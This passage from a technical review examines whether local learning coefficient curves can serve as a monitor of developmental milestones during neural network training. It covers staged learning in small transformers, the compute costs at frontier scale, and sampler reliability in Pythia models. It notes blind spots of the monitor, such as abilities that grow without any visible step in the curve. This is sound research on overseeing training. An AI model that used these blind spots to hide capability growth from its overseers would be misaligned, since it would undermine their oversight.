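The free energy formula allows for such falls. But Hoogland and colleagues note that an ideal Bayesian learner would not have settled on the more complex solution in the first place, whereas gradient training reached that solution and then simplified it.

The slight rise in LR5 may not mean anything. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the estimate with different random numbers in the sampler, the standard deviation averaged 4.2 over training, which is more than the entire change of 3.56. They reduce this noise in the curves by giving the sampler the same sequence of random numbers at every checkpoint. The boundary at step 320,000, where the long fall ends, seems more reliable than the rise after it, because five training runs with different seeds all produced the same five stages, with very little variation.

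### What simpler measures would have shown

In the regression model, the loss curve clearly shows the first two of the four boundaries between stages, at steps 1,000 and 40,000, but not the later two. In the language model, the loss curve doesn't clearly show any of the boundaries. So measuring the LLC revealed divisions in training that someone watching only the loss would have missed.

The sceptic claimed more broadly that almost any measure of large changes would have found the same stages. Hoogland and colleagues tested one family of alternatives on the regression model, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. They tracked the sum of all the curvatures (its trace) and the steepest curvatures (its largest eigenvalues). Together, these measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries.

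The LLC and the Hessian-based measures of curvature sometimes moved in opposite directions. From about step 20,000, the LLC was still rising while the curvature fell, and at about step 120,000 the curvature began to rise while the LLC kept falling. The steepest directions dominate the Hessian's summary numbers, whereas the LLC also reflects the flat and nearly flat directions, where these networks were changing.

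This answers part of the objection, but curvature is only one alternative. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* describes another, which doesn't involve the LLC. The researchers ran every checkpoint on the same inputs, compressed the outputs to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, and plotted the model's path through that space. Turning points that stayed in the same place when viewed from several angles marked two developments in the language model, one of which was induction. The method can mislead, because even a random walk traces smooth curves with turning points when compressed this way. Still, it shows that measuring behaviour alone can reveal some milestones without a hand-written list of skills.

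### A general solution that gives way to memorising

The last experiment gave the regression model a new rule in every sequence. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) instead drew the rules from a fixed list and varied its length from one rule to 32,768. They also trained a model with no limit on the number of rules. The transformers had 2.65 million parameters.

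When the training rules come from a fixed list, a model has two good strategies. One is ridge regression, a standard way to fit a rule to examples, which works for any rule. The other is to memorise the list and predict with whichever rules best fit the examples so far. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training rules but fails on new ones.

With lists of 16 to 128 rules, the models first moved towards the general solution, and their loss on new rules fell towards the level of ridge regression. The loss rose again as they switched to memorising. This turning point came at step 14,700 of 150,000 with 128 rules, and at step 3,180 with 32 rules. With 362 rules or more, the models reached the general solution and stayed there.

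Carroll and colleagues explain this with the trade-off in the free energy formula. The general solution is less accurate but simpler, so training should favour it early and the memorising solution later. This explanation requires the memorising solution to be more complex than the general one, and increasingly so as the list grows. The estimated LLC of the fully trained models did rise with the length of the list, and it overtook the LLC of the general solution at about the length where the two-step behaviour began.

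Other findings fit less well. The memorising models' LLC stopped rising above 32 rules, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. The formula also implies that memorising should eventually win for any finite list, but with long lists it never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including limited capacity, too little training and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning, but couldn't settle on one.

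The most telling result for milestone monitoring is in an appendix that plots the LLC of each model over the whole of training. For some of the shorter lists in the intermediate range, the estimate spikes at about the time the model starts to switch away from the general solution. For the longer lists, the spike is smaller or missing. In those runs the switch came close to or during a period when the LLC was falling in all the models, probably because of the same kind of weight collapse as in LR3 and LR4, and that decline may have hidden the spike. The models were losing the ability to handle new rules, which matters a great deal to anyone relying on them. The whole-model LLC curve showed this change in only some runs, while a test on new rules showed it in all of them.

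### Following single attention heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, computed a refined LLC curve for each of the 16 attention heads in the same small language model. The curves start out similar and then diverge.

When a standard clustering program grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the jobs the heads did. Wang and colleagues had identified those jobs separately, by replacing each head's output with its average and finding the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. They found previous-token heads, a current-token head, induction heads and heads that memorise "multigrams", which are common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent. Second-layer heads with a higher LLC tended to have memorised more multigrams, while heads with a low LLC did jobs that a short rule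 can describe, such as matching brackets.

Wang and colleagues then compared the two induction heads on different kinds of data. On ordinary text, the heads had nearly the same LLC at the end of training. On computer code, one had a much higher LLC, and the researchers predicted that it had specialised in patterns common in code. When they disabled it, the model's predictions that got worse did tend to involve punctuation and special characters. The heads' LLC curves on code also peaked several thousand steps apart, indicating that the heads had formed at different times, and disabling each head in turn confirmed this. The LLC curve for the whole model had not shown that the induction circuit formed in two stages.

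In earlier experiments, the LLC had mostly led researchers to structures they already knew about, but here it led to a new one. Wang and colleagues used text generated by a one-layer transformer as the data, because it contains only the patterns a simple model can learn. From LM3 onwards, the multigram heads in the first layer seemed to hold less and less information about those patterns. Disabling them still did the most damage to multigram predictions, though, so they were still working on multigrams. The researchers guessed that these heads were shifting from simple multigrams to helping the second layer with harder ones.

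To check, they used sentences with nested brackets and interfered only with what the first-layer multigram heads pass to one bracket-matching head in the second layer. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the point in training when they expected the heads to have changed roles. By the end of training, it had little effect on brackets without nesting.

This is the strongest evidence that researchers can use LLC curves to find something they weren't looking for. It took a good deal of skill, even in a network with only 16 heads. The researchers had to think of using a smaller model's output as the data, notice which curves behaved oddly, and then test the idea with ordinary interpretability tools. Wang and colleagues say they cannot vouch for the estimated values, though they expect the order of the heads to be right.

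### Timing, cause and the choice of boundaries

In all this work, researchers computed the curves without knowing in advance what the network would learn. Hoogland and colleagues contrast this with progress measures that others had built for particular tasks, which require someone to understand the mechanism first. Interpreting the stages, however, relied on earlier knowledge. The tests for bigrams and induction heads came from years of research on the same kind of network, and where researchers had no such knowledge, as in LM5, they left the stage unexplained.

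Hoogland and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between changes in the LLC and changes in structure. They show only that the two coincide in time, and because a network changes throughout training, a determined search will find something in most stretches of it. One way to measure how often matches arise by chance would be to place boundaries at random, run the same tests and count how many stages seem to match. The search found nothing in LM5 and LR5, which suggests it wasn't so loose that it always succeeded, and the match at step 900 is close enough to be hard to dismiss.

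The timing of milestones also limits their use for early warning. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* defines milestones as the endpoints of stages, when some structure or behaviour has finished forming, so a milestone marks a change that has already happened. Any advance notice would have to come from the climb before it, and none of these experiments tested whether a monitor could use that climb to predict which change was coming.

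The range of networks is narrow too. The language models had no MLP layers, the feed-forward blocks that transformers normally have between their attention layers, although the regression models did. Hoogland and colleagues call their two models case studies and warn that models with other architectures, data or training settings may develop differently. They expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to affect the whole-model LLC enough to show up as separate stages.

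The threshold in the plateau rule matters wherever the LLC pauses without changing direction. Two of the four boundaries in each of the two models are such pauses, including the well-supported boundary at step 900.

Using logarithmic time also affects these pauses, because the slope against the logarithm of time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number. If the LLC rises by 1 per 1,000 steps, the logarithmic slope is 0.9 at step 900 and 17 at step 17,000. With a fixed threshold of, say, 2, only the first would count as a plateau. The ordinary slope is the same at both steps, so using it could give a different number of late stages.

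The findings also depended on closely spaced checkpoints. The researchers saved a checkpoint of the language model every 10 steps and used every tenth one for most of the analysis. If they had saved only every 1,000 steps, LM1 would have ended before the first checkpoint after the start, and the only evidence of the fall in LM3 would have been two checkpoints, at steps 7,000 and 8,000.

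## What estimation costs as models grow

In the small-model experiments, the compute bill hardly mattered. A frontier training run costs so much that even a few per cent on top is a serious expense, so a developer would want a price for an LLC curve before agreeing to one. Most of the price is sampling, and the number of tokens the sampler processes is

$$\text{checkpoints}\times\text{components}\times\text{chains}\times\text{steps per chain}\times\text{tokens per step}$$

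A chain is one uninterrupted run of the sampler from the checkpoint. Researchers run several chains to see whether they agree, and often discard the first part of each, called the burn-in, because early draws still depend on the starting point. For a whole-model curve, the number of components is 1. Estimation also requires compute to find workable sampler settings, memory for the sampler and storage for the checkpoints.

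### What researchers have spent so far

For their regression transformers of 2.65 million parameters, Carroll and colleagues ran 8 chains of 4,000 steps per estimate and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. The estimates took about one TPU-hour per training run (a TPU is Google's AI chip). That is little compute in absolute terms but not relative to training. One estimate takes 32,000 steps and training took 150,000 with the same batch size, so five estimates process more data than the training run.

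The ratio improves in larger models because their training runs are much longer and researchers have not lengthened the chains to match. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated LLCs for Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They ran 4 chains per estimate, each with 200 steps for models below a billion parameters and 100 steps for larger ones, up to 6.9 billion. Each step processed 32 texts of 2,048 tokens, so each estimate for the larger models used about 26 million tokens.

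One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. At that rate, a curve through all 154 public checkpoints would take about 540 chip-hours. The sampler was roughly four to six times less efficient than good training code. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one estimate takes about $10^{18}$ operations, which an H200 could finish in under 20 minutes at its rated speed, and well-tuned training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of that speed.

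The published example that used the most compute is a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers during reinforcement learning. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, sampled around it to find which training examples caused a bias. The measurement used 4 chains of 100 draws each, with 30 steps between draws, and took about 2,000 hours on B200s, a newer Nvidia chip.

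Most of those hours probably went on evaluating losses rather than on sampling. The method needs the loss on each of 74,508 training examples at every draw, or about 30 million evaluations in total. The sampler processed only 192,000 examples (12,000 steps with 16 examples each). Even if sampling takes three times as much compute per example, because it also has to compute gradients, it accounts for about 2 per cent of the work. A plain LLC estimate with the same chains might therefore have taken around 40 chip-hours.

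### The price of a curve for a frontier run

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and estimates the LLC with 4 chains of 400 steps, using batches of 32,768 tokens. Each estimate uses about 52 million tokens. Estimating the LLC at 1,000 checkpoints uses about 52 billion tokens, or 0.35 per cent as many as training.

The compute needed for each estimate depends heavily on the number of steps. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives typical settings of 4 to 8 chains, each with 100 to 500 burn-in steps and 200 to 1,000 draws, or 1,200 to 12,000 steps per estimate. The table applies the published step counts to the same illustrative run, keeping the batch at 32,768 tokens.

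| Settings taken from | Model they were used on | Steps per estimate | Cost of 1,000 checkpoints, as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdshals and colleagues | 1–6.9 billion parameters | 400 | 0.09% |
| Illustrative example | – | 1,600 | 0.35% |
| *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* | Typical range | 1,200–12,000 | 0.26–2.6% |
| Wang, Donoway and Murfet | 9 billion parameters | 12,000 | 2.6% |
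| Carroll and colleagues | 2.65 million parameters | 32,000 | 7.0% |

These shares assume that the sampler runs as efficiently as training. If it stayed four to six times slower, as in the Pythia study, the illustrative 0.35 per cent would become 1.4 to 2 per cent. Estimating a whole-model curve still looks feasible under most of these settings.

Estimating a separate curve for every component of a large model would take more computation than training it. A large transformer might have 5,000 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and measuring each one at 1,000 checkpoints would mean processing 262 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as in the training run. When the sampler moves only one head's weights, it still needs a forward pass through the whole network, but the backward pass can stop at that head. Averaged over the layers, this saves about a third of the computation, which brings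 the total down to about 12 times that of the training run. A budget of 1 per cent of training compute would cover one whole-model curve and two component curves.

### Sharing draws between measurements

Some measurements can share one set of draws, which reduces the total compute. Elliott and Murfet (2026) explain in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* that a susceptibility equals a covariance across the draws between some quantity of interest and the loss on some data. Once the draws exist, researchers can use them to compute as many of these covariances as they like. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used this to relate 15 benchmark losses to every training example. In *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, Hoogland (from the small-transformer study) reports that a related method gives results for individual tokens at no extra compute, though he lists scaling among its caveats.

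Sharing draws across kinds of data shifts compute from sampling to scoring, because each draw has to be run on each kind. Suppose the monitor in the illustration keeps 400 draws per checkpoint and scores each one on 50 kinds of text, with 32,768 tokens of each. Scoring needs only forward passes, which take about a third of the compute of a sampling step, so over 1,000 checkpoints it uses about 1.5 per cent of the training compute. Sampling separately for each kind of text would use 17 per cent.

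This doesn't help with an LLC for one component, because the effect of moving that component alone can't be measured from a draw that moves the whole model. Elliott and Murfet's covariances include observables localised to a component, but each of these still has to single out its own component.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) sampled parameters for one component at a time. They covered all 144 components of Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints, or 22,176 combinations. This was feasible partly because they measured the loss on 128-token strings of nested brackets. A monitor meant to detect unexpected abilities would need far more varied text.

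Ji and colleagues also replaced much of the sampling with a direct calculation. If the loss rises as a parabola around the checkpoint, its curvature in each direction determines the LLC estimate. These curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, which is far too large to store, so they approximated the distribution of eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by random vectors. One such calculation gives the estimate at every temperature and localization strength, which avoids a sweep over those two settings. The method still needs a separate calculation for each component, and it covers only the parabolic part of the loss.

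### Whether larger models need more draws

The low cost estimates for whole-model curves depend on a claim by Timaeus that the number of samples needed grows far more slowly than model size. Timaeus called this "highly sublinear" scaling a remarkable empirical fact, but published no curve with the claim and did not give the model sizes, the accuracy it required or how many repeated runs agreed.

There is a theoretical reason to expect something like it. The draws' excess loss is described by a gamma distribution, in which a single independent draw gives an LLC estimate with mean $\lambda$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\lambda}$. One draw is typically off by 20, or 5 per cent, if $\lambda$ is 400, and by 200, or 0.5 per cent, if $\lambda$ is 40,000. So the larger the LLC, the fewer draws an estimate needs for a given percentage accuracy.

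Monitoring, however, depends on detecting changes in the LLC. With $N$ independent draws at each of two checkpoints, the error in the difference between the two estimates is about $\sqrt{2\lambda/N}$. Detecting a rise of 30 at three standard deviations therefore takes $N=\lambda/50$ draws per checkpoint, which is 8 when the LLC is 400, 800 when it is 40,000, and 80,000 when it is 4 million. For a milestone of a fixed size, the number of draws grows in proportion to the LLC of the whole model. Using the same random numbers at every checkpoint, as Hoogland and colleagues did, should reduce the error in the difference, but nobody has published how much this helps in a large model.

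The problem has not shown up so far because the estimates for large models are small. Urdshals and colleagues report values in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and they list this among the method's problems. If those values are too low, the small number of draws may result from the same fault.

The formula also counts only independent draws, and neighbouring steps of a chain are not independent. Urdshals and colleagues had to shrink the sampler's step size from $10^{-3}$ for the smallest Pythia model to $3\times10^{-6}$ for the largest, which makes neighbouring steps more correlated. The effect can be estimated roughly where the loss is nearly flat, because there the main force on a parameter is the spring pulling it towards the checkpoint. In the ordinary form of SGLD, the spring closes a fraction $\epsilon\gamma/2$ of the distance to the checkpoint at each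 step, where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\gamma$ the localization strength. With their $\gamma$ of 300, that fraction is 0.15 in the smallest model, so a chain loses most of its dependence on its starting point in about 7 steps. In the largest model the fraction is 0.00045 and the same loss takes about 2,200 steps, but the chains were 100 steps long.

Their sampler adapts its step size to each parameter, which probably shortens the forgetting time, perhaps tenfold. Even so, the chains may have ended before exploring the nearly flat directions, which are what distinguish the LLC from ordinary measures of curvature. Several short chains can agree closely because they all started at the same point, so "consistent measurements" are weak evidence that there were enough draws. The reward-model study used a still smaller step size but a much stronger spring, and ran each chain for 3,000 steps.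 The same calculation gives a forgetting time of about 400 steps, so those chains had time to settle. The two studies of models with billions of parameters differ by a factor of 30 in chain length, and neither length is a measurement of how many steps a model needs.

Other research doesn't settle how the computation grows with the number of parameters. Theory about SGLD's computational cost has concentrated on the data. *On the Computational Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues, 2026) shows that small batches are more efficient than using the full dataset at every step, except when the dataset is small. That supports sampling a language model with small batches, but the paper estimates computation in terms of dataset size, batch size and accuracy, which leaves the effect of parameter count open.

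The best test would use models whose true LLC is known. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built such a set from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices and have LLCs that can be calculated exactly. Their networks have up to about 100 million parameters, but only up to about 10,000 for less specially chosen parameter settings, because the exact calculation becomes infeasible. Plotting the number of steps needed to reach a fixed error against network size on such a benchmark would give direct evidence for or against the claim, though only for linear networks.

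Above 100 million parameters, there is no known answer to check published estimates against. Ji and colleagues report that the estimator and related methods have reached the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 9-billion-parameter reward model, which is short of Timaeus's target for 2025. Wang, Donoway and Murfet retrained a 27-billion-parameter model using results from the smaller one, but they did no sampling on it. Reusing results this way makes sense for choosing training data, but it doesn't help a monitor, which has to measure the model being trained.

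All these models are also dense, so every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. A short chain on small batches might give the rarely used blocks very little signal, but none of these studies tests this.

### Finding the settings

Researchers have to choose the step size, temperature and localization strength before this sampling starts. Carroll and colleagues tried different step sizes and temperatures on a few runs and checkpoints, looking for a range where the estimate stopped depending on the step size. They then checked the chains with standard convergence tests. One test, which compares the beginning of a chain with its end, suggested that most chains were far from converged. They discounted this result because the drift was small, below 1 per cent at 16 of the 25 checkpoints and below 2 per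 cent at 22.

The practice has not changed much since. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November 2026), the researchers swept all three settings over several checkpoints and judged the results mainly from plots of the loss along each chain. They added values until one combination worked at every selected checkpoint, and describe better tuning as an important direction for future work.

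A sweep with five values for each of three settings, tried at five checkpoints, takes 625 estimates. That would add more than half to the compute needed for a 1,000-checkpoint curve, which is manageable if it happens once. But these researchers tuned on checkpoints from a finished run. During a live run the later checkpoints don't exist yet, so the settings have to be chosen early and may stop working later. If the chains start to diverge two thirds of the way through, switching to a smaller step size or stronger localization could produce a change in the curve that looks like a milestone. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* found that estimates for one unchanged model shifted steadily with the logarithm of the localization strength. After a change of settings, the monitor would therefore have to estimate every earlier checkpoint again.

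Automatic tuning might prevent this, but it is at an early stage. Many older sampling methods propose a move and then accept or reject it, and the acceptance rate shows whether the step size is sensible. SGLD accepts every move, so its acceptance rate can't be used this way. *HyperMC* (Tan and Jiao, 2026) instead uses the kernel Stein discrepancy, which measures how far a set of draws is from the intended distribution using only the draws and the gradients at them. The method tries many candidate settings in short runs, discards the worst and runs the rest for longer. It repeats this with different initial numbers of candidates, so that a setting that looks bad early on gets another chance.

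HyperMC did better than grid search on logistic regression, matrix factorisation and Bayesian neural networks, which are standard statistical test problems and much easier than a large transformer. For a large model, the discrepancy used to gauge the draws would itself be burdensome to compute, because it compares every draw with every other, while an LLC estimate needs only a running average of the loss. Storing 400 draws of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and their gradients takes about 11 terabytes at two bytes per number.

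The tuning search also uses compute. Under the procedure's budget rule, with its default of keeping a third of the candidates at each round and a longest run of 81 units, one search uses about as much compute as 25 full-length runs. Searching once would add little to the total, but retuning at every checkpoint would raise the illustrative 0.35 per cent to about 9 per cent. Tan and Jiao still call efficient and broadly applicable automatic tuning an open problem.

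### Which costs bind

Memory use looks manageable. An adaptive sampler stores four numbers for every parameter: its current value, its value at the checkpoint, its gradient and a running average of its squared gradients. At four bytes per number, the 6.9-billion-parameter model takes up 110 of the H200's 141 gigabytes, which leaves little room for a second chain on the same chip. A dense model with a trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes, or about 115 H200s.

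Those 115 chips, working at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would need about two hours for one estimate in the illustration, and about 80 days for 1,000 checkpoints. That is fast enough to keep up with a three-month run, using a tiny fraction of the chips that train the model. Storage is also manageable. At two bytes per parameter, 1,000 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model fill 2 petabytes, and the developer needs to keep them all in case monitoring has to restart with new settings.

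The costs that limit this monitoring come from finer measurement and unreliable settings. A developer could try to save money by measuring components only at the few checkpoints where the whole-model curve shows a change. In the illustration, measuring 5,000 components at just 20 checkpoints still costs 23 to 35 per cent as much as training. The saving also depends on the whole-model curve, which is least likely to show the small changes that researchers wanted component curves to detect.

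## Whether the estimates keep their meaning in large models

Each point on an LLC curve is an estimate from a sampler. The theory supports that estimate only if the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss and the sampler draws from the intended distribution. Neither condition is safe to assume for a large transformer in the middle of training. Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so the estimate can't be checked against it.

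### Why a stable estimate can still be wrong

A checkpoint from the middle of training has not yet reached a minimum, and this lowers its estimate. The sampler's draws move towards the minimum, where the loss is lower than at the checkpoint, so the average excess loss shrinks and, if the minimum is far enough away, turns negative. Ji and colleagues work out the simplest case, a single parameter $w$ with loss $\tfrac12(w-b)^2$ and a checkpoint at $w=0$. The true LLC is 1/2. With $n\beta$ and the localization strength $\gamma$ both set to 100, their formula gives an estimate of 0.25 if the checkpoint is exactly at the minimum. The estimate falls to 0.16 if the minimum is 0.05 away, and to −0.125 if it is 0.1 away, even though further training could then lower the loss by only 0.005. A model's distance from the nearest minimum changes as learning speeds up and slows down, so an LLC curve can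 bend while the shape of the landscape stays the same.

Ji and colleagues avoid this by replacing the usual loss with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from the checkpoint's own predictions. The checkpoint is then a minimum by construction. But the estimate measures how tightly the model's current behaviour constrains its parameters, which is not quite the same as how tightly the data constrain them.

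The sampler, SGLD, has been proved to converge to the right distribution, but the proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. A loss of $w^4$ violates this. Its gradient is $4w^3$, so with $n\beta=1$ and a step size of 0.01, a draw at $w=11$ jumps to about −16, then to about 61, and never comes back. *From Global to Local* proves that the assumption fails for every deep linear network with more than one layer, and it probably fails for other networks with degenerate minima too. An LLC estimate, however, needs good sampling only near the checkpoint. Hitchcock and Hoogland find that this local sampling often works, but describe the reason as an open problem.

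Exact LLCs are known for only a few kinds of network. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* adds two-layer networks whose hidden neurons square their input. In these networks, a hidden neuron with $d$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights typically adds $(d+p-1)/2$ to the LLC, up to a ceiling set by the size of the input and output. The formula subtracts 1 because larger incoming weights can make up for smaller outgoing ones. No comparable formula covers large transformers.

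### A benchmark with known answers

The largest networks with known LLCs are the deep linear networks in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark. Many different chains of matrices give the same product, so these networks have highly degenerate loss landscapes.

They compared five samplers: plain SGLD, two adaptive versions (one based on the optimiser RMSProp, the other on Adam), and two that carry momentum from step to step. Each estimate came from the last 10 per cent of a single 50,000-step chain.

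Every sampler came close to the true LLC on average at some step size, but a large share of the plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. The adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. They were also better at ranking solutions by LLC, and they ranked them correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. This helps monitoring, which depends only on changes in the LLC.

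Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version, partly because its failures are easy to see. When the step size is too large, the loss along the chain spikes and the estimates overshoot the theoretical maximum by orders of magnitude. The Adam version degrades gradually, with no clear warning. They also tracked single attention heads in a four-layer transformer, where they had no correct values to compare with. The RMSProp version gave consistent curves, while plain SGLD could return estimates that looked plausible but were wrong.

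The benchmark is less reassuring for models with billions of parameters. Its chains had 50,000 steps, while those that Urdshals and colleagues ran on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had 100. Hitchcock and Hoogland could also tune the step size against known answers, which isn't possible for a transformer.

The errors also depended on the kind of solution. In small networks, where exact LLCs could be computed for less degenerate solutions, both adaptive samplers systematically overestimated those LLCs, but they were much more accurate on the most degenerate solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. If it carries over to transformers, the estimate will fall too far when a network moves to a simpler, more degenerate solution, because the sampler's overestimate will shrink along with the true LLC.

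In deep linear networks, the LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. In general it can be lower, because of weakly constrained directions such as a parameter $w$ along which the loss rises as $w^4$. Deep linear networks have no such directions, so the benchmark also can't show whether a sampler handles them correctly.

### What the sampler did to Pythia-1B

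Ji and colleagues ran what they describe as the first test of whether such estimates agree with an independently established mechanism in a pretrained language model. They studied how Pythia-1B, which has 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks), closes nested brackets. After "( [ ] (", for example, the correct closing bracket is a round one. The model's top prediction is the correct closing bracket 59.5 per cent of the time, and most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually allowed at that point.

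They found the circuit for this task without using any geometry. They switched components off, traced what each one passed on to the others, and identified 26 that encode the brackets, track which are open, look up the type of the latest open one and write the answer. To test this, they erased the part of the components' output that represents the open brackets. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. When they erased random parts of the same size, accuracy stayed between 58 and 63 per cent.

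They then checked how far the usual sampler moves the weights, using four checkpoints, five single components and the whole model. With the standard software library's localization strength of 100 and chains of 160 steps, the median chain moved the weights by about three times their typical size at the smaller of two step sizes and about seven times at the larger. No chain ended in the region where the model's predictions were nearly unchanged, which Ji and colleagues defined mainly by a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats.

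At the smaller step size, the chains fine-tuned the model on the bracket strings used for sampling. For the whole model at the final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets fell from 1.38 nats to 0.81. The estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss from the loss at the sampled weights, so it gives a negative number when sampling lowers the loss. Most of the estimates were negative, with a median of −172.

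An earlier sweep used a much smaller $n\beta$ and a looser spring, and noise dominated. The whole model's loss rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats. Guessing evenly among the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.83, so the sampled weights predicted little better than chance.

A stronger spring doesn't solve the problem. Holding the weights to within about 5 per cent of their typical size takes a localization strength of about 700,000, which is 7,000 times the standard value. At that strength the pull of the loss is negligible beside that of the spring, so the data barely affect the draws. The draws become random jitter of a size the researcher has chosen (in Bayesian terms, the prior).

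These results come from the plain sampler and a loss scored only on closing brackets. Urdshals and colleagues used an adaptive sampler on ordinary text, with a localization strength of 300, so their chains may have behaved better. But a weight that the data don't constrain eventually spreads by about $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. At that strength this is 0.058, more than twice the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B, which Ji and colleagues' figures imply is about 0.024. If the draws spread less than 0.058, it was because the chains were short, and the estimates then depend on the number of steps as well as on the model.

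### What the estimate counts

Ji and colleagues replaced the chains with small random displacements, checked that each one preserved the model's predictions, and found that the loss in this region is almost exactly a parabola. For a parabola, the LLC estimate has a closed form:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{s_i}{1+s_i}, \qquad s_i = \frac{n\beta\,\mu_i}{\gamma}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the curvature of the loss in direction $i$, an eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, and $s_i$ compares the pull of the data in that direction with the pull of the spring. If the data pull 100 times as hard as the spring, the direction adds 0.495 to the estimate, close to the 1/2 that a pinned parameter adds. If the two pull equally hard, it adds 0.25, and if the data pull a hundredth as hard, it adds 0.005. The formula is therefore a soft count of the directions in which the data pull harder than the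 spring.

Such a count is well defined only if the curvatures fall into two groups, some large and the rest practically zero. The table shows two hypothetical networks. The first has 100 directions with curvature 1 and is flat in all others. The second has the same 100 directions, plus 10,000 with curvature 0.001 and a million with curvature 0.000001.

| $n\beta/\gamma$ | Estimate with a gap in the curvatures | Estimate without a gap |
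|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 31 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 554 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 9,546 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 255,000 |

The first network's estimate settles at 50, its LLC, once the setting is large enough. The second network's estimate keeps rising because each increase in the setting adds another group of weak directions to the count.

Pythia-1B is like the second network in that Ji and colleagues found no gap in its curvatures. In the middle of the range of settings they examined, the estimate for the typical component grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in $n\beta/\gamma$. Over the next two tenfold increases it grew by factors of 6.7 and 8.4. Multiplying these typical factors together, a 10,000-fold increase in $n\beta/\gamma$ raises the estimate almost 900-fold, so no setting gives a value that could be called the component's LLC.

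The localization strength $\gamma$ matters in the same way, because dividing it by ten has the same effect on $s_i$ as multiplying $n\beta$ by ten. If the curvatures were spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, then under the formula the estimate for one unchanged model would shift steadily with the logarithm of $\gamma$.

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates change with the inverse temperature, although in principle any value should give the same answer. They write that the one value with a theoretical justification is too small for stable sampling in their setting. They cite a proof, by Murfet and a co-author, that the temperature sets the resolution at which the sampler measures the landscape. On this reading, a different temperature gives a legitimate measurement at a different scale. In practice, Urdshals and colleagues keep the settings fixed throughout training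 and compare only estimates from the same model.

Fixing the settings removes one source of false changes in the estimate but leaves another. A fixed $n\beta/\gamma$ acts as a fixed curvature threshold, and training can push directions across it without building anything new. In Pythia-1B, the count in the middle range grows roughly as the 0.6th power of $n\beta/\gamma$. Doubling every curvature has the same effect on the formula as doubling this ratio, so it would raise the estimate by about half. Anything that rescales the whole loss landscape, including a change in the learning rate, could therefore look like growing complexity.

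### Comparing the estimates with a known circuit

With the circuit established, Ji and colleagues asked whether a component's geometry changes when its role does. They measured its role by setting its output to zero and recording how much the model's predictions changed. They measured its geometry by the Fisher trace, which is the sum of all the curvatures, and by the soft count at a high value of $n\beta/\gamma$. The LLC estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace when the spring is tight. The soft count is closer to what the theory means by an LLC.

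For each component, they correlated changes in the Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the component's causal effect, controlling for overall loss, weight size and training step. The median rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the correlation was positive for 97 per cent of components.

Most of that correlation comes from a trend shared across the whole model, so it is less encouraging than it looks. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own causal effect with the median effect across all components, the correlation was 0.50, almost the same as before. When they used the effect of another component chosen at random, it was still 0.26. The Fisher traces of different components also rose and fell together, so monitoring one component's trace would mostly track changes in the whole model. The median correlation between any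 two components' traces over training was 0.91, compared with 0.47 for their causal effects.

The soft count is more specific, since its changes correlated at 0.40 with the component's own causal effect and at 0.13 with the median effect. But the correlation was only 0.09 for the 26 components in the circuit, which mattered most here, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it.

Ji and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how many directions matter from how much they matter. Suppose a component's output is $s\theta$, where $\theta$ is its one parameter and $s$ is how strongly the rest of the network uses it. The data determine $\theta$ for any nonzero $s$, so the LLC is always 1/2, while the effect of removing the component grows with $s^2$. The circuit components became more important in this way, growing stronger along directions the data already constrained. An ability that develops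 by such strengthening could become powerful without any step in the LLC.

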